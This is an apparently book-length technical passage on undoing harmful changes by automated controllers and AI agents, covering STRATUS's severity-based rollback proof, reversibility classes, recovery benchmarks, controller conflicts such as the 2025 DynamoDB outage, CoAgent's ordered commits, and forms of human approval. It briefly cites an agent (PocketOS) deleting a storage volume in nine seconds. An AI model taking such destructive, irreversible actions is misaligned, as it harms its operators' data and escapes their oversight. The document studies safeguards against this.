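When a monitor finds that a change has done harm, the platform has to undo it. Engineers use the word "undo" for three different operations:

- **Reverting** puts a setting or structure back to its saved earlier state. If the 12 GB cache causes trouble, the shop's tuner sets it back to 4 GB.
- **Restoring data** copies lost or damaged records back from a backup. Anything written since the backup is missing, or someone has to add it separately.
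- **Compensation** is a new action that offsets an effect nobody can reverse. If an agent charges customers twice, the shop can refund them, but some of them may have gone overdrawn in the meantime.

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting long database transactions into steps, each with its own compensating step, and called the result a "saga". Compensation suits effects that have already left the system. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification. Some effects can't be compensated for, so Tallam proposes deciding in advance which actions an agent can compensate for, and requiring explicit permission for the rest.

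All three operations need preparation before the change. Nobody can rebuild a dropped database from nothing, so before a tool in *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes, it saves the information needed to undo the write.

### Transactional No-Regression

STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a system of language-model agents that repairs failures in cloud services without waiting for a person. Its formal guarantee, called Transactional No-Regression, is meant to let an agent try a repair that might fail, without leaving the system worse than it was before.

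"Worse" needs a number, so they define a severity score:

μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

Here s is the state of the system, |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| is the number of service-agreement violations, and |L| is the lost capacity, counted in unhealthy machines. The positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each count matters. With weights of 1, 5 and 2, four alerts, one violation and three unhealthy machines give a severity of 4 + 5 + 6 = 15. If the whole system is down, severity is infinite.

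The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

1. **One writer.** Only one agent at a time can change the system, and it holds a lock while it does so.
2. **Faithful undo.** The undo operation returns the system exactly to its saved state.
3. **Limited length.** One attempt at a repair contains at most K commands. Chen and colleagues set K to 20, because success rates levelled off after about 15 steps.

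Before each attempt, the agent records the current state. It then runs its commands and recomputes the severity. If the system is still up and severity is no higher than before, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, a separate undo agent restores the recorded state.

STRATUS saves the earlier state of each changed object on a stack, and its undo agent follows a fixed procedure to restore those states from the latest change to the first. If a tuner raises the cache from 4 GB to 8 GB and then to 12 GB, restoring the saved values in the original order would leave the cache at 8 GB instead of 4 GB. STRATUS also refuses commands that cannot be undone or replaces them with ones that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

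In one of the paper's examples, a repair fails on a service with a severity of 15. The agent stops every copy of the service, installs a new version and starts three copies again, but the new version is faulty. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30. Since 30 is more than 15, the undo agent restores the old version, and severity returns to 15. In a successful upgrade of the same kind, severity rises from 15 to 22 and then falls to 11, and the agent commits the change. A rule that stopped at the first rise in severity would have blocked the successful upgrade too.

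### Why severity never ends up higher

Let b be the severity when STRATUS first detects the failure. The claim, proved by induction, is that severity is at most b in every "visible" state, meaning every state outside an unfinished attempt.

The first visible state has severity b, so the claim holds there. Now suppose it holds for the current visible state. There are three ways to reach the next one:

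- An agent only reads from the system. Nothing changes, so severity is still at most b.
- An attempt ends and the agent commits it. The commit rule requires severity to be no higher than before the attempt, so it is at most b.
- An attempt fails and the undo agent reverses it. Faithful undo brings back the previous visible state, where severity was at most b.

The claim therefore holds after any number of attempts. The three cases also prove the slightly stronger result that severity never rises from one visible state to the next. But they don't prove that it ever falls, because an agent could commit one useless repair after another at a constant severity of 15.

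The proof is short because its assumptions are strong. The assumption of faithful undo, in particular, includes most of what an operator would want to know.

### Repairs with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, which run small but live cloud systems and inject faults such as a wrong network port. Using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, STRATUS solved nine of the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab (69.2%) and nine of the 18 in ITBench (50%). The best competing agents solved 46.2% on AIOpsLab and 9.2% on ITBench.

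They then removed parts of the system to see what undo contributed:

| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Retries without undo | 23.1% | 50% |
| Retries with undo | 69.2% | 50% |

On 13 AIOpsLab problems, retrying from the state left by a failed repair solved only one more problem than a single attempt. Undoing the failed repair before retrying solved another six. Failed repairs had usually made the system harder to fix. The sample is small, but the difference is large.

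Undo made no difference to STRATUS's score on ITBench. In eight of the benchmark's problems, STRATUS found that restarting the failed parts cleared the alert. Chen and colleagues note that restarts may not work on real faults that persist, such as a wrong setting or broken hardware. They also warn that without undo, side effects that trigger no alert may stay in the system unnoticed.

Results on a newer benchmark, *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), are more mixed. It has 90 problems, including disk errors and self-sustaining overloads, and several of its creators also worked on STRATUS. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, STRATUS repaired 78.5% of the failures, against 75.6% for Claude Code, a general coding agent using the same model. Clark and colleagues credit this to undoing and retrying. Even when its first diagnosis was wrong, STRATUS repaired the failure 61.5% of the time, after an average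 of nearly four attempts.

When the study added brief, unrelated disturbances like those in a real data centre, STRATUS fell to 61.1% while Claude Code stayed at 76.3%. The study attributes the general effect of noise to agents pursuing the wrong fault. The commit rule could be another weakness, though the study did not test this. An unrelated alert that starts during a good repair raises the severity score and can trigger an undo, while one that ends during a bad repair can hide the damage.

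### Where the guarantee stops

The rise to 30 in the failed repair is hidden only from STRATUS's other agents, and customers are affected until the undo finishes. The limit of 20 commands doesn't cap how severe the failure becomes or how many minutes it lasts. STRATUS also allows nine retries, so one fault could put customers through ten such attempts. An attempt can crash the whole system and still satisfy the guarantee, as long as the undo works afterwards.

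The severity score also misses any damage that does not raise an alert, break a service agreement or disable a machine. Deleting the shop's old storage volume would do none of these, so severity would stay the same and the commit rule would accept the deletion. STRATUS's restrictions on destructive commands are meant to catch such cases first, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may not cover every destructive action. The commit rule would also accept turning off the database's log writes, because the score would not change unless a crash lost some orders.

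A weighted sum can also hide a bad trade-off. With the weights of 1, 5 and 2, a change that clears six minor alerts but causes a new service-agreement violation lowers severity by one, so the agent commits it.

A change can't be undone exactly once anyone outside the system has acted on it. Suppose a faulty new version of the shop's website shows the wrong prices for ten minutes. The undo agent can restore the old version, but 40 customers have already bought at the wrong prices and received confirmations. The shop now has to compensate for the error, for example by honouring the sales or cancelling them with an apology.

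The proof also assumes that only the agents change the system. A live system can get worse because of a flash sale or a failing disk, and undoing a configuration change won't reverse those. If a configuration change causes an overload, retries can keep it going, so the shop could stay down even after the old configuration is restored.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot handle two agents writing at once. They also call perfect undo a practical challenge when applications have their own data or interact with outside systems, and say some operations need compensation beyond restoring the saved state. *POLAR* (2026) also objects that STRATUS records how to undo its actions while it is taking them, so nobody can audit the rollback until after execution. An operator who had to approve a repair would have to do so without seeing how the undo would work.

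### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, proposed in November 2026 that every action an agent can take should carry a label that states how far someone can undo it. They define five classes and suggest a policy for each:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
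| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

An action is R1 if there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent already has the authority to restore that state without help, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the change. An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect. Unclassified actions count as R4.

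The scheme fits the shop's four proposals as follows:

| Proposal | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the cache to 12 GB | R1 or R3 | The tuner can write back 4 GB, but the scheme puts changes to availability in R3, and this one could take the shop offline |
| Add the customer and date index | R1 or R2 | Dropping the index removes it, but PostgreSQL also updates its estimates of the table's rows and pages during the build, and those stay |
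| Drop the tax-region index | R2 | Rebuilding gives an equivalent index, at a known cost in time and load |
| Delete the storage volume | R4 | Without a backup, the archive is gone |

The class of the volume deletion depends on the shop's preparations. If only the cloud provider's staff could recover the volume, as at PocketOS, the deletion is R3. If the tuner first makes a complete copy, verifies it and has permission to restore it, the deletion could count as R1 for as long as the copy exists. The shop can allow this and still follow the advice to keep backups where the agent can't reach them by letting the tuner read the backup but not delete it.

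Reversibility is separate from severity, as Waghmare and Sufi stress, so an R1 label does not mean that a change is harmless.

The labels are also hard to agree on. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools that agents use. Sufi then reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings an AI had suggested, and classified 148. Of those, only 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher. Much of the disagreement was about assumptions, such as whether outsiders might have noticed the change. Operators should therefore test labels on their own platforms.

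### Later work that an undo destroys

Waghmare and Sufi also ran undo operations on real files and databases. In one test, an agent created a database table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo dropped the table. This left the database looking exactly as it had at the start, so the undo was perfectly faithful by the definition in STRATUS's proof, even though it had deleted the new row.

In all eight cases where a colleague had edited a file after the copy was saved, restoring the copy also erased that edit. Merging the versions kept the colleague's edit when it was in a different paragraph from the change being undone. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left a person to resolve the conflict.

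A simple guard that helps with both databases and files is to undo a change only if the current value is still the one the agent wrote. In the database test, this conditional undo restored the old value when nobody had touched the row since the agent's change, and did nothing when someone had. The shop's tuner should therefore set the cache back to 4 GB only if it is still at 12 GB. If an administrator has since changed it to 6 GB, the tuner should leave it alone and report the conflict.

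The guard protects later work but can leave the harmful change in place. It also doesn't detect indirect dependence. If staff have written a new report that relies on the customer and date index, dropping the index will slow that report, even though nobody has changed the index itself.

### Saved copies and regenerated undos

If nobody saved the old state, an agent can try to work out what it was. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, compared this approach with restoring a saved state, using an agent that handled simulated airline customers. The changes were to the agent's own instructions. They judged an undo by the share of tasks that had the same outcome after the undo as before the change.

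A language model's output varies from run to run, so even an unchanged agent matched its own earlier outcomes on only 95% of tasks. With its saved instructions restored, the agent also matched on 95% of tasks, so restoring them fully recovered the old behaviour. This is expected, because the restored text is identical to the original.

Wang and Qi then hid the old instructions and asked a language model to write an undo. Its three attempts matched the original agent on 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks, compared with 98% for an unchanged agent, an average shortfall of 16 percentage points. The automatic check had refused to install any of the three, so these figures show what would have happened without it. The three attempts were also close rewrites of one another, so they are weak evidence about regenerated undos in general.

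*EvoUndo* (2026) reports a similar gap in a larger test. When later changes had affected other parts of the system, saved snapshots recovered all 300 tasks and generated undos recovered 243. When later changes had affected the same part, snapshots recovered 159 and generated undos 131. Snapshots recovered every task that generated undos did. But they failed almost half the time in the second case, so saving a copy does not solve the problem of later changes to the same part.

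A database knob's old value is a single number, so a tuner should always save it. The tuner's own state is easier to overlook. OnlineTune updates its model after every trial and can relax its safety rules, so an operator who reverts a bad setting may leave in place the model or the relaxed rule that led to it. Keeping earlier versions of the model and the rules would let the operator revert them together.

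Wang and Qi also measured effects that an undo can't reverse. A changed version of the agent altered the outcome of 17% of customers' tasks while it was live, beyond normal variation. Twenty outcomes changed from success to failure and 18 from failure to success, so the average hardly moved. A monitor that tracked only the success rate would have shown almost no change.

They conclude that a change should go live without a person's approval only if the platform has kept the old version and has measured how reliable its automatic check is. The two conditions protect against different failures, so even a reliable check cannot make up for a missing old version.

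### When the agent does not know what happened

An agent has to know whether a change took effect before it can undo or retry it. A network failure can leave this unclear, because the server may have carried out the command but lost the connection before confirming it.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents deal with this. Despite its name, it mainly measures whether an agent can finish a task correctly after a fault, without doing anything twice. The main test used 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription, sending a bank transfer or changing a database's schema. Sah and colleagues ran 2,880 pairs of trials, with each pair running the same task once normally and once with the confirmation lost. The pairing separates agents that can't recover from agents that couldn't do the task at all.

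Two small open models completed 83.5% of the tasks in normal conditions. On those tasks, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. When the agents simply tried again, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate, such as a second charge. Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed about 79% of tasks in normal conditions, but with simple retries they recovered in only about 21% of those.

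The results depended heavily on when the fault occurred. On four tasks that allowed the comparison, the commercial models recovered at these rates:

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault halfway through | Confirmation lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Try again with a request label | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check first, then try again | 77% | 26% | 75% |

A request label lets the server recognise and ignore a repeated request, but only if the server supports such labels, and few of the servers in the test did. When Sah and colleagues added support to all 12 tasks, recovery after a lost confirmation rose from 33% to 97%, with no duplicates. The improvement required a change to the server but no better model or prompt.

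Faults halfway through a change were much harder to recover from. In the database task, some of the new tables existed but the records describing them did not, and none of the methods recovered. A database that can run the whole schema change as one transaction avoids this, because an interrupted transaction leaves no partial changes.

The tests used simulated services with one fault at a time, and 12 tasks are too few for precise rates. The basic problem is real, though, and the shop can reduce it by writing commands that have the same result if the tuner sends them twice. "Set the cache to 8 GB" is one such command. If the tuner instead sends "Add 4 GB to the cache" twice, a 4 GB cache grows to 12 GB rather than the intended 8 GB.

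### Recovery in practice

Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, looked for public evidence of how recovery works outside the laboratory in 50 systems: 26 coding agents, 12 platforms for long-running agents and 12 research prototypes. The review found 128 reports of someone using a recovery feature in real work. The feature recovered the work fully in 19 reports and partly in 54, failed in 45, and had an unclear result in ten.

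Features that return a system to an earlier state had some of the worst results. Rollback succeeded fully in one of 15 reports, and resuming from a saved checkpoint in one of 27. For example, a user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved changes, much as a row was lost in Waghmare and Sufi's test. Another agent, Kilo Code, reversed its own edits but not those of the agents it had delegated work to. Logs did better, leading to full recovery in seven of 25 reports and never failing outright, because people could use them to find out what had happened and repair the damage themselves.

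These figures are not failure rates. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users was an entry on a public issue tracker, where people report problems but not successful undos. Language models also did the initial classification, though Hapuarachchi checked every final label.

The review's evidence about which features exist is stronger. Of the 38 systems in practical use, 37 offer sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated environment, and 37 offer human approval. None offers compensation for effects that an agent has already had on outside systems. Two come close, but they only clean up their own records when a later step fails. Compensation has been described for six of the 12 research prototypes and measured for three, but Hapuarachchi found no public report of anyone using it in real operation.

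Research on agents has generally given little attention to undoing changes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next, and describes rollback as the rarest capability.

Database tuners can undo their changes more easily than most of these agents can, because a tuner's common actions have a simple inverse. Azure's service can drop an index it has created, and SQL Server can return to an earlier query plan. A coding agent with command-line access is not limited to a fixed list of actions like these. Tuners lose this advantage as they become agents with wider access.

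### Which changes undo can make safe

The harm from a change that someone later undoes is roughly:

harm per minute × (minutes to detect it + minutes to undo it) + whatever the undo leaves behind

All three parts are small for the customer and date index. The shop can let the tuner build this index by itself, provided the shop monitors individual queries and saves the old query plans.

The cache is different because the harm per minute can be high. If the shop takes 30 orders a minute, and a crash takes two minutes to detect and eight to repair, the shop loses up to 300 orders, even though the setting can be fully restored. Undo is enough for a small increase, but for the jump to 12 GB the shop also needs a limit that prevents the crash, such as the 8 GB cap.

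Detecting a mistake is the slow part of undoing the removal of the tax-region index, because nobody will miss the index before the next quarterly report. Before dropping it, the shop could hide it from queries while the database keeps it up to date, as Oracle's invisible indexes allow. If the report needs the index, the tuner can make it visible again at once. The drawback is that writes stay slightly slower for another quarter.

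A deleted storage volume can be restored only if someone has prepared for it beforehand. The shop could copy the volume to cheaper storage, check that the copy opens, and keep it until an accountant confirms that nobody needs it. Deleting the last copy would still be irreversible, so the tuner should not have permission to delete it.

Prevention is also the only real protection against a data leak, a payment to the wrong account or an email to every customer. Compensation can reduce the harm, but it depends on people outside the shop cooperating, and the review found no working agent system that offers it.

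## When several controllers change the same platform

The safeguards described so far check one change at a time. But a large platform may have several controllers (programs that monitor and change it), such as an index tuner, an autoscaler and a program that cuts cloud bills. A change can pass its own controller's checks and still cause harm, because those checks don't account for changes the other controllers make.

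### Two safe changes that fail together

Suppose the shop runs an index tuner and a cost optimiser on its orders database. On the busiest days, the machine uses 9 GB of its 16 GB of memory, including 4 GB for the cache. Both controllers must leave at least 2 GB free on those days.

The index tuner proposes building the index on customer and order date and enlarging the cache to 8 GB so that the index stays in memory. The cost optimiser proposes moving the database to a cheaper machine with 12 GB of memory, because the database has never used more than 9 GB.

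| Change | Cache | Everything else | Machine | Memory left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 GB | 5 GB | 16 GB | 7 GB |
| Index tuner's only | 8 GB | 5 GB | 16 GB | 3 GB |
| Cost optimiser's only | 4 GB | 5 GB | 12 GB | 3 GB |
| Both | 8 GB | 5 GB | 12 GB | −1 GB |

If both controllers run their checks on Monday morning, both checks pass. Both changes are live by the afternoon, and the database runs out of memory on the next busy day.

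If the controllers had taken turns, whichever went second would have found too little memory and stopped. Database researchers call this kind of conflict "write skew", in which two transactions read the same data, each changes a different part of it, and together they break a rule that each obeyed alone. Databases can prevent write skew in their tables, but that protection doesn't normally cover their own settings or the size of the machine.

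Taking turns also fails if the second controller relies on old measurements. If a cost optimiser uses last month's peak, its figure will still be 9 GB the day after the cache has grown.

Uncoordinated tuners can also miss better settings. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified and Efficient Coordinating Framework for Autonomous DBMS Tuning*, point out that learned tuners treat the rest of the configuration as fixed, even though the best way to divide memory between stored query results and table data depends on which indexes exist. Their framework, UniTune, divides tuning time among the tuners and passes each one's changes to the others. In their comparison, workloads ran 1.4–14.1 times faster with UniTune than with other methods. UniTune tunes offline, so it does not coordinate controllers on a live database.

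### Controllers that reverse each other

Two controllers with different goals can also undo each other's work indefinitely. The shop's index tuner might build an index because order pages are slow, and the cost optimiser might drop it because it takes up storage. The pages slow down again, so the tuner rebuilds the index. Each decision serves that controller's own goal, but the shop pays for a new build every time.

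This has happened on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. Red Hat's *Failure creating minimum HPA replicas via Argo CD in RHOCP 4* describes an autoscaler that kept raising the number of copies of a program to at least two while a deployment tool kept resetting it to one, so copies started and stopped in an endless cycle. Strimzi (2026), whose software runs the data-streaming system Kafka on Kubernetes, reports a similar loop. Kyverno, a policy tool, added a note to every object in the system, Strimzi's controller removed the note because it was not in its specification, and Kyverno added it again.

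*Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2023) collects 16 Kubernetes failures caused by interactions of this general kind. In one, the scheduler treated an even spread of programs across machines as a preference, while another controller enforced it as a rule. That controller kept evicting programs, and the scheduler kept putting them back in the same places.

Kivi looks for such conflicts before they happen by modelling the controllers and trying every order in which they could act. In tests based on eight real cases, it never needed more than three machines and six program copies to reproduce a failure, and every check finished within 25 minutes. An operator could therefore find many conflicts by checking a small model. Kivi covers only six controllers, though, and it can't prove that a larger system is free of conflicts.

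Kubernetes can also record which controller owns each setting. Under Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* rules, a request to change another controller's setting fails unless the sender forces it. But this check applies only to one type of request, so ordinary updates still go through. The documentation also advises controllers to force changes to objects that they own and manage. Strimzi's controller first tries without force, logs any conflict and then overwrites the other value. Two controllers that both do this will keep overwriting each other's values, though engineers can identify them from the log.

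Ownership would not have prevented the shop's memory failure. The index tuner would have owned the cache size and the cost optimiser the machine size, so neither would have changed the other's setting.

### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a conflict between automated processes took down DynamoDB, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud database, in the company's Northern Virginia region. The processes, which were conventional programs rather than language-model agents, maintained DynamoDB's records in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses.

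AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the automation worked. A program called the Planner regularly wrote a plan that listed which load balancers (machines that distribute requests) should receive traffic, and how much. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied these plans to DNS. They ran independently in separate locations so that updates would continue if one failed. The outage developed in five steps:

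1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use. It was, so the Enactor began updating DynamoDB's addresses one by one.
2. This Enactor fell far behind. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. A faster Enactor applied one of the newest plans to every address, then started a clean-up that deleted much older plans.
4. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had not repeated its check, which was now out of date.
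5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now live. The main address no longer pointed to any machine.

The Enactors did use locks. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained in a talk (automatically transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*) that each address had its own lock, which stopped two Enactors from changing it at once. The slow Enactor fell behind because it failed to get a lock several times in a row and waited after each failure. When it got the lock, nothing checked whether its plan was still current.

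The next plan should have repaired the damage, but a safety feature prevented this. With every update, the Enactor also saved a pointer to the plan in use so that engineers could return to it, and neither step took effect unless both succeeded. The plan in use no longer existed, so saving the pointer failed, and every new update failed with it. Many of the engineers' repair tools also relied on the Enactor.

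The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. One alarm pointed directly to the cause, but hundreds were going off, and engineers took 15 minutes to find it. They identified the DNS problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25 a.m. Customers could connect again by 2:40 a.m., nearly three hours after the start.

Other services took longer to recover. AWS's system for starting new virtual machines relied on DynamoDB to keep track of its physical servers. When DynamoDB returned, so many servers needed to re-register that their attempts timed out and rejoined the queue, which kept the system overloaded until engineers limited new work and restarted machines. The event lasted about 14 and a half hours. Some customers' Amazon Redshift data warehouses were unavailable until 4:05 a.m. the following day.

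AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide because the same failure could have happened in any region. DynamoDB could run for days without them, though it could no longer add capacity automatically. According to Howard, engineers had fixed and validated the code by 22 October and installed it in every region by 28 October. AWS also promised protections against incorrect DNS plans, a limit on how much capacity its load balancers can remove automatically, and tests of the recovery process that had become overloaded.

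The blog Surfing Complexity (2025) notes that five features, each meant to improve reliability, contributed to the outage: the multiple Enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the saved pointer. Ordinary tests were unlikely to find the problem. Howard said a test might run a million times without producing the sequence of events that triggered it. After the outage, engineers built a mathematical model of the system and found that the original design was correct. Later code changes had introduced the fault, so a proof made at the design stage would not have caught it.

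### What coordination costs

The simplest way to prevent such conflicts is to let only one program change the platform, as STRATUS's guarantee assumes. The shop's tuner and cost optimiser would send their proposals to this program, which would check and apply them one at a time. But an urgent repair might have to wait for a three-hour index build. And if the program fails, no controller can change the platform, which is why AWS ran three Enactors instead of one.

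Locks let several programs write, but each must first reserve what it needs. The shop could have one lock for everything that affects memory, and each controller would hold it from the start of its check until its change is live. This works well if the wait is short. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that language-model agents lengthen the wait because a model may take minutes to choose a command that runs in milliseconds. Two agents can also block each other forever if each holds a lock that the other needs.

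Most locks expire, so that a crashed program does not hold one forever. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes another risk that this creates. Suppose the cost optimiser takes the memory lock for 10 minutes and then freezes for 15. The lock expires, and the index tuner takes it and enlarges the cache. The optimiser then resumes as if it still held the lock and moves the database to the smaller machine.

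A version check at the moment of applying the change prevents this. The documentation of etcd, a store for shared configuration, describes one form, in which each request carries a number and the resource itself rejects any request whose number is outdated. If DynamoDB's automation had compared plan numbers in the same all-or-nothing step that changed the address, it would have rejected the old plan. The clean-up needed a similar check that the plan it was deleting was not in use.

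The version number has to cover everything the decision depended on. If the shop gave the cache size and the machine size separate version numbers, both Monday changes would pass, because each controller changed a setting that the other had only read. A single version number for the whole memory budget would make the later change fail.

But a broad version number also blocks more harmless changes, as the stricter guards did in Zheng and colleagues' tests. A Kubernetes blog post (2022) gives the example of ten programs that update the same object at once. In the worst case, only one succeeds in each round and the rest have to retry, which takes about 50 attempts in total. An ordinary program can retry quickly, but an agent may have to repeat several minutes of reasoning.

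Ordered commits avoid some of this waste. The platform assigns each controller a place in a queue before it starts, lets them all work at the same time, and ensures the result is the same as if they had run one at a time in that order. This requires a way to correct work that arrives out of order.

### How CoAgent orders changes

CoAgent, from Lyu and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses ordered commits for language-model agents. They demonstrate the problem on a Kubernetes system where three services were running a faulty version of their software. One agent had to find and repair these services, and another had to create a trial copy of one of them. The repair agent listed the faulty services before the trial copy existed, and the other agent copied the service before it was repaired. Both reported success, but the trial copy ran the faulty version. If either agent had finished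 before the other started, the copy would have run the correct version.

To prevent this, every tool in CoAgent declares which objects it reads and which it changes. A conflict exists when one agent changes something that another has read or changed. CoAgent handles the two cases differently:

- **An agent has read a value that is now out of date.** If an agent earlier in the order changes the value, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which decides whether the change matters and redoes only the steps that depended on it. In the example, the second agent corrected the version of its trial copy and kept the rest.
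- **Two changes to the same object arrive in the wrong order.** If the earlier agent's change arrives late, CoAgent normally undoes the later agent's change, applies the earlier one, and then restores the order. If the later change simply replaces the whole value, the late one would have no lasting effect, so CoAgent only records it.

Notifications go only from earlier agents to later ones. If they went both ways, two agents could keep invalidating each other's work. For example, if one agent sets x to half of y and another sets y to half of x, every change by one would make the other start again.

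Each CoAgent tool has three parts so that its changes can be undone. "Prepare" saves whatever the undo will need, "exec" makes the change, and "reverse" restores the earlier state. For a command that drops a database, "prepare" first copies the database's structure and all its rows, which can take a long time if the database is large. CoAgent deletes this copy when the agent's work is committed, so recovering the database after that requires a separate backup.

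Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, cannot be undone. CoAgent delays these until every agent earlier in the order has committed, so that no earlier change can invalidate them. This protects against conflicts between agents, but a payment to the wrong account would still go out once the agent's turn came.

Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on ten pairs of tasks that they had designed to conflict, with ten trials of each. They compared it with running one agent at a time, with no coordination, with locks, and with a method that restarts an agent when it detects a conflict:

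| Method | Average speed | Time in the trial-copy example | Correct result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1× | 50.2 s | Yes |
| No coordination | About 1.5× | 31.8 s | No |
| Locks | 1.04× | 53.1 s | Yes |
| Restart on conflict | 0.93× | 63.7 s | Yes |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 32.8 s | Yes |

Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. Locks saved almost no time because the agents read widely at the start and then blocked each other, on average 0.81 times per trial. Compared with running one agent at a time, restarting used 83% more language-model input and output, and CoAgent used 15% more.

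CoAgent's results were about 5% less accurate than those of agents running one at a time. In five of the 100 trials, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered. CoAgent's proof of correctness assumes that agents always judge notifications correctly. The agents used an inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 flash, and a stronger one might make fewer mistakes.

The tests also involved only two agents at a time, in a simulated office and on a small Kubernetes system. They do not show how CoAgent would perform with 20 agents on a busy production database.

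Writing the tools by hand is laborious, so CoAgent has a separate agent build them when needed. This agent may inspect the system but not change it. Over 71 operations tasks, it built 25 tools. Of these, 12 could change the system, and all 12 had a working undo operation. Agents with these tools completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with unrestricted command-line access. The gain came mainly from the tools' cues about what to check, rather than from better coordination.

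The tools' declarations matter as much as the protocol. CoAgent could warn the cost optimiser that the larger cache had left too little memory for the move, but only if the shop's index tool declared that it used the memory budget as well as the index.

### Changes from outside the scheme

CoAgent's guarantee holds only if every action on the shared system goes through one of its tools. If an administrator changes the cache by hand, CoAgent does not notify the agents or include the change in its order of actions, and a later undo could erase it.

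Even a planned handover between a person and a controller can go wrong. The Kubernetes documentation gives the example of a user who has configured three copies of a program to run and then turns on an autoscaler. To avoid conflicts, the user removes the number from their configuration. If they do this before the autoscaler has set a value, Kubernetes falls back to its default of one copy, which may be too few for the traffic. Waiting until the autoscaler has taken over the setting avoids this problem.

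Outside services are harder to include in the shop's queue of changes. The cloud provider may restart a machine for maintenance, and the payment company may change how many requests it accepts, without either knowing about the queue. The most the shop's controllers can do is measure these conditions again just before they act, and the conditions may still change in between.

If the database or cloud platform enforces version checks itself, they cover more writers than CoAgent does, because an administrator's command has to pass the same check as an agent's. But administrators often need to bypass normal procedures in an emergency, so the shop should have a switch that pauses all its controllers, as AWS did. An administrator can then make repairs without a tuner reversing them. The switch must not depend on any of the controllers it stops.

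## What people should approve

A switch that lets an administrator pause every controller is one kind of human oversight. People can also take part at other points:

- **Approving each change.** The tuner proposes a 5 GB cache and waits until an administrator agrees.
- **Approving a range.** An administrator decides once that the cache may be anywhere between 4 GB and 8 GB. The tuner acts freely inside that range and asks only when it wants to leave it.
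- **Supervising.** The tuner acts without asking, while a person watches and can stop it.
- **Reviewing afterwards.** A person reads the record of what the tuner did and corrects its rules.

Supervision works only against harm that develops slowly. An administrator might stop a tuner while response times climb over ten minutes, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. A later review would not have saved that database either, though it could prevent another deletion.

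### Levels of autonomy

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Agents*, sort agents that work with data into six levels, modelled on the car industry's scale for self-driving. The levels describe who runs a task and who answers for the result. The survey does not pair them with forms of approval, but a rough match is possible:

| Level | What the agent does | Closest form of oversight |
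|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; people do all the work | None needed |
| L1 | Answers questions, and a person checks and applies the answer | Approving each change |
| L2 | Carries out steps in a process that people designed | Approving a range |
| L3 | Designs and runs the process itself | Supervising |
| L4 | Looks for problems and solves them unasked | Reviewing afterwards, if anything |
| L5 | Invents new methods | None |

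The match is approximate because a capable agent can still need permission. In the autonomous data stack that Agarwal and colleagues propose, agents would design, run and repair everything, which is at least L3. But people would clarify the goals and approve every action that changes the system's state.

It also makes little sense to give a tuner the same level of autonomy for every action. The shop could let its tuner set the cache within a range and build certain indexes, but only let it suggest deleting a storage volume.

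At L4, according to Zhu and colleagues, people hand over full responsibility as well as the work. The shop can hand over the work, but its customers will still blame the shop if their orders disappear.

### The arithmetic of approval

Agarwal and colleagues' rule sounds modest, but every new knob value changes the system's state. Suppose a company has 100 databases, each with a tuner that makes a change every three minutes, and a person needs two minutes to review a change:

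- Decisions per day: 100 × 480 = 48,000
- Review time per day: 48,000 × 2 minutes = 96,000 minutes, or 1,600 hours

The reviews would take 200 people working eight hours a day, including weekends. Even one database would need two full-time reviewers. Cutting each review to ten seconds would reduce the staff to 17, but ten seconds is too short to find out whether a quarterly report needs an index.

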